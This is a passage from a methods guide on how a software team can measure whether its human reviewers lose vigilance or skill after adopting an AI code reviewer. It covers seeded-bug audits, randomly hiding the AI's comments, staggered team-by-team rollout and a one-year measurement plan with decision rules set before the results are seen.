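Reviewers may look harder because they know an audit is under way, or because the seeds make bugs more common, which weakens the prevalence effect. Planting a bug in only 1 in 100 pull requests would reduce the second problem, but a team that merges 50 pull requests a week would then need more than six years to collect 170 seeded reviews.

A team can't fully avoid this trade-off. It should treat the result as a probable upper limit on everyday vigilance and keep the share of seeds the same in every period so that periods are comparable. Some teams may welcome the extra attention from reviewers, but they shouldn't assume it will last after the audit ends.

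#### It wastes reviewers' time

If each review takes half an hour, 170 seeded reviews take 85 hours. Much of that time is still useful if the team puts the seeds in changes it needs, because the reviewers' other comments improve the final code. Building the seeds, checking them and scoring the results are extra work. The audit is only worth running if the team would change something in response to the results.

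#### Managers may use it against individuals

Suppose ten equally skilled reviewers each get five seeded bugs, and each reviewer catches half of such bugs in the long run. By chance, about two of them will catch at most one bug and about two will catch at least four, so a manager who ranked them by these results would be rewarding and punishing luck.

The people who run the audit should give managers only the team's total and store individual results under code numbers. They can still give each reviewer private feedback. Stack Exchange suspends people who repeatedly fail its audits, and some users resented the audits. One called them condescending, and another wrote that the audits had made them give up reviewing. Losing reviewers' goodwill would hurt a software team more, because the team relies on them to keep looking for bugs when there is no audit.

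#### A seed could reach users, or hide a real attack

An automatic block can fail, so at least two people who aren't reviewing the seeded bugs should have the full list of them. After every release, they should check that it contains no planted code. Security flaws that would be dangerous even for an hour belong in a separate copy of the repository, although people may review less naturally there.

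Another developer, responding to Prayank, raised the risk that someone caught adding a real vulnerability could claim it was only a test. If the team records every seed on the list before submitting it, that excuse fails for anything not listed. Having a second person approve each entry also makes it harder for one developer to register a real vulnerability as a seed and keep quiet if nobody notices it.

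## How can a team tell whether the AI reviewer caused the change?

If human reviewers catch fewer of the problems the AI misses than they did a year ago, the AI reviewer is only one possible cause, because teams tend to adopt it while much else is changing. To isolate its effect, a team has to compare otherwise similar reviews that differ in what AI output the reviewers saw or how long they had worked with the AI.

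### Other reasons for a falling catch rate

| Rival cause | How it lowers the catch rate | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| More and larger pull requests | People have less time for each line | Compare changes of similar size in equally busy weeks |
| AI-written code | Its faults may be unfamiliar | Calculate separate rates for AI-written and human-written changes |
| Staff turnover | Newcomers know the code less well | Follow the same people over time |
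| Rarer bugs | People miss more of what they seldom see | Keep the share of seeded bugs constant |
| Better AI models | The bugs that remain are harder | Use only seeded bugs that the old and new models both miss |

These causes can be large. At the company whose output tripled, He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Turnover can also lower a team's average even if no individual reviewer gets worse. If ten reviewers each catch 50% of bugs and four are replaced by newcomers who each catch 30%, the team's average falls to 42%.

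The AI reviewer may itself cause some of these changes. After maintainers began using Copilot reviews, human-written pull requests changed about a third fewer files, according to Xu and colleagues. A manager deciding whether to keep the tool may want to know its total effect, including any effect on workload. But to measure its effect on vigilance, the team needs to compare people with the same workload.

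### Four catch rates that separate the explanations

Suppose a team measures how many bugs human reviewers catch among those the AI reviewer misses. It measures this when it introduces the AI reviewer and again a year later, using bugs of matched difficulty. Each time, the human reviewers see the AI's output on some pull requests but not on others. The catch rates in this example are invented.

| | At the start | After a year of use |
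|---|---|---|
| AI output hidden | 50% | 45% |
| AI output visible | 42% | 25% |

Deskilling would show in the top row, where the unaided catch rate falls by 5 percentage points. Complacency would show in the gap between the rows, which grows from 8 points at the start to 20 points after a year. This growth suggests that complacency increases with exposure. A team that measured only the bottom row would see a 17-point fall and couldn't tell that 5 points came from weaker unaided performance and 12 from greater reliance on the AI.

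The gap counts as complacency only if the AI's record doesn't justify checking less. The team can test this by comparing how much less reviewers check for bugs the AI almost always catches and for bugs it often misses. If the reduction is the same for both, reviewers aren't adjusting to the AI's error rate.

The 5-point fall could also come from something else that happened during the year. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google dealt with a similar problem when it studied whether seeing certain adverts changed how willing people were to click on adverts in general. Google showed two groups different adverts for months, then showed both the same ones. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned earlier.

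A software team could randomly choose half its reviewers to use the AI for six months, then have everyone review without it. Comparing the two halves would cancel out events that affected everyone. To follow complacency as it develops, the team could occasionally show AI comments to the half that doesn't normally see them, so that both halves are reviewing with the AI but only one is used to it.

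Random choice matters because people who like using AI may differ from those who don't. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports that in the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had asked the AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but those who asked may have been slower to begin with.

Short randomised experiments have produced conflicting results on what happens when the AI is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 12 fraction problems then solved fewer problems alone than a control group, and skipped more. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for a task harmed people's answers to follow-up questions without it. Both tested people soon after they used the AI, so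 neither shows the effect of months of AI review.

### Hiding the AI's comments on random pull requests

The simplest way to measure the gap between the rows is to hide the AI's comments from the reviewer on a random share of pull requests. The author still sees them, so the team can still fix the bugs the AI finds. Meta's trials of AI-written patches show that this is practical. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports that when Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers, authors applied them about as often as before.

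Reviewers will notice that the AI's comments are missing and may look harder than usual, which would exaggerate the gap. Reviewers who got used to skimming on earlier pull requests may also keep skimming when the comments are hidden, which would make the gap too small.

Medical researchers face the same problem when hospitals switch between treatments. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* (Lee, Middleton and Mahar, 2024) describes a trial that left a month between treatments so the effects of one could fade before the next began. A software team could likewise hide the AI's comments for several weeks at a time and ignore data from the first week or two of each period. That would show whether a habit fades, but reviewers would also get practice at working unaided.

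### Showing the comments after the human review

A team can also withhold the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted a review, as Tufano and colleagues suggested after their experiment with GPT-4's reviews. The team then has a record of what the reviewer found before seeing the AI's comments, and the reviewer can still use them afterwards.

The main weakness is that people may ignore advice that comes late. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others had to record their own first. Those who recorded their own first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed. They took no longer overall but found the AI less useful.

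The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but they also followed its mistakes, so seeing its advice first improved their accuracy only slightly. Delaying the advice therefore made little difference to accuracy in this experiment. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who read an AI summary after reading customers' reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all. A software team could reduce the risk that delayed advice has no effect by requiring someone to accept or reject each AI comment before the change merges.

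Delaying the AI's comments also doesn't give a true unaided catch rate, because reviewers know the AI will check the code after them and may search less carefully. A team can run sessions with no AI to measure how much more reviewers are able to find.

### Introducing the AI reviewer team by team

A company with several teams can introduce the AI reviewer to some before others and use a method called difference-in-differences:

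effect = change in teams with the AI reviewer − change in teams without it

Suppose the catch rate on matched bugs falls from 50% to 38% in teams that get the AI reviewer, and from 54% to 49% in teams that don't. The estimated effect of the reviewer is −12 − (−5), or −7 percentage points, because the rate would have fallen 5 points anyway.

This method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the AI reviewer, both groups' catch rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The assumption fails if, for example, the teams that get the AI reviewer first also lose their most experienced people that year. The method also assumes that people didn't start reviewing differently in anticipation of the tool.

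Teams can check whether their catch rates moved together before the tool arrived, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such checks often miss real differences in trends. They also warn that if the tool's effect varies, using teams that already have it as the comparison group can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. Randomizing the order in which teams get the tool makes it more plausible that their catch rates would have moved in parallel without it. Lee and colleagues call this a stepped-wedge trial when every group starts without the treatment and eventually receives it.

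Few companies have enough teams for a precise answer. If one of five teams gets the AI reviewer first, that team has a one-in-five chance of showing the largest fall in catch rate even if the AI has no effect. The result also combines all of the AI reviewer's effects, including changes in the size and number of pull requests.

### If everyone already uses the AI reviewer

Once every team has the tool, no comparison group remains for later periods, as *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) explains. The company that He and colleagues studied had this problem.

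Such a team can still hide the AI's comments at random to measure how much reviewers rely on them now. It can also measure unaided ability today and watch for further decline. Or it can randomly choose some reviewers to work without the AI for three months, then test everyone without it. If that group finds more bugs than the others, a break from the AI restores some of the ability reviewers have lost. But without an old record, the team can't know how much they had lost before the first test.

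### The candidate measures compared

| Measure | What it measures | Delay | Cost | Main confounder | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review logs | Comments, approvals and viewing time | Days | Low | Workload | Easy |
| Escaped defects | What the whole process lets through | Weeks to months | Low | Amount of code written | Moderate, by relabelling bugs |
| Defect retrospectives | How known bugs got past review | Months | Medium | Bugs nobody has found yet | Moderate |
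| Seeded-bug audit | Catch rate on AI misses at work | Months | High | Reviewers' extra alertness | Hard if the seeds stay secret |
| Delayed AI comments | What people find before seeing the AI's comments | Weeks | Medium | Knowing the AI will check next | Moderate, by running another AI |
| AI-free sessions | Unaided ability | Months for a trend | Medium | Practice at the test | Hard under supervision |
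| Comprehension audits | Understanding of a change | Days | Medium | Memory of the change | Moderate, by cramming |

Review logs are easy to collect, but a team needs to filter out bot activity first. At the company He and colleagues studied, bots accounted for about 38% of review records and about half of all comments.

### A one-year plan for 40 developers

A team of 40 can't measure all four catch rates precisely. Detecting the 12-point growth in the earlier example would take about 500 seeded reviews for each rate, or 2,000 in total. The plan below therefore measures unaided ability in separate sessions and saves the seeded bugs for the second half of the year, when people are used to the AI.

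| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Get reviewers' consent, write down the decision rules, collect a year of old logs and hold the first AI-free session |
| 2 | Switch on the AI reviewer |
| 2–6 | Build about 130 seeded bugs and keep the 40 or so that the AI misses |
| 4 and 8 | Hold further AI-free sessions |
| 7–12 | Run the seeded-bug audit |
| 12 | Hold the last AI-free session and apply the rules |

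**AI-free sessions.** Thirty randomly chosen developers attend all four sessions and look for five bugs in each. That gives 150 attempts in month 1 and 150 in month 12, enough to detect a fall in the share of bugs found from 50% to about 34%. The other ten developers attend only the last session, which gives a rough idea of how much practice has raised the thirty developers' scores.

**Seeded-bug audit.** Each developer reviews six seeded bugs, and the team pools the results. The 240 seeded reviews are 5% of the total if each developer opens about 20 pull requests a month, close to the 21 that He and colleagues recorded in early 2025. The seeded bugs should be of types the AI often misses, in code where failures would be serious, so that the AI's record gives people little reason to check less.

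The team hides the AI's comments from reviewers on a third of all pull requests, including a third of the seeded ones. With 80 seeded reviews hidden and 160 visible, the team could distinguish a rate of 50% from one of about 31%.

Every month, the team uses its logs to record pull request size, reviews per person and viewing time, excluding bots. These figures help the team check other possible causes of the change, but it doesn't use them to decide the result.

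If each seed takes an hour to build, each seeded review takes half an hour and each session takes an hour and a half, the plan takes about 450 hours, or 11 per developer, plus time for scoring.

### Rules to set before seeing the results

The team should decide what counts as a serious loss before it collects data. These rules use a threshold of 15 percentage points, and all intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

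| Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|
| Erosion through lost ability | The AI-free catch rate falls, the interval excludes zero, and sensitivity (d′) falls too |
| Erosion through complacency | People catch fewer seeds with the AI's comments visible than with them hidden, and the interval excludes zero |
| Calibrated reliance | Both intervals rule out a loss of 15 points or more, and people spend less time on the kinds of change where the AI is reliable |
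| Inconclusive | Anything else |

Both kinds of erosion can occur together. If the ten first-timers do much worse than the others in month 12, practice may be hiding a decline, so the team should treat a steady AI-free result as inconclusive.

Suppose reviewers find 78 of 150 bugs in the first AI-free session and 74 of 150 in the last. The change is between a fall of 14 percentage points and a rise of 9, which rules out a serious loss of ability. In the audit, they catch 38 of 80 seeds with the AI's comments hidden and 44 of 160 with them visible. The gap is 20 points, with an interval from 7 to 33, so the team concludes that its reviewers have become complacent. It could respond by delaying the AI's comments in high-risk code.

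An inconclusive result is quite likely. Even if the AI had no effect on what reviewers catch, both intervals would rule out a 15-point loss only about 44% of the time. The team could run the audit for another year to narrow the intervals, but it shouldn't loosen the rules after seeing the results.

The audit can show that seeing the AI's comments caused a gap, because the team chose at random when to hide them. A drop in ability across the AI-free sessions could have another cause, since the same developers may also have stopped writing code by hand. Another team in the company that doesn't have the AI reviewer yet could take the same sessions as a comparison group.
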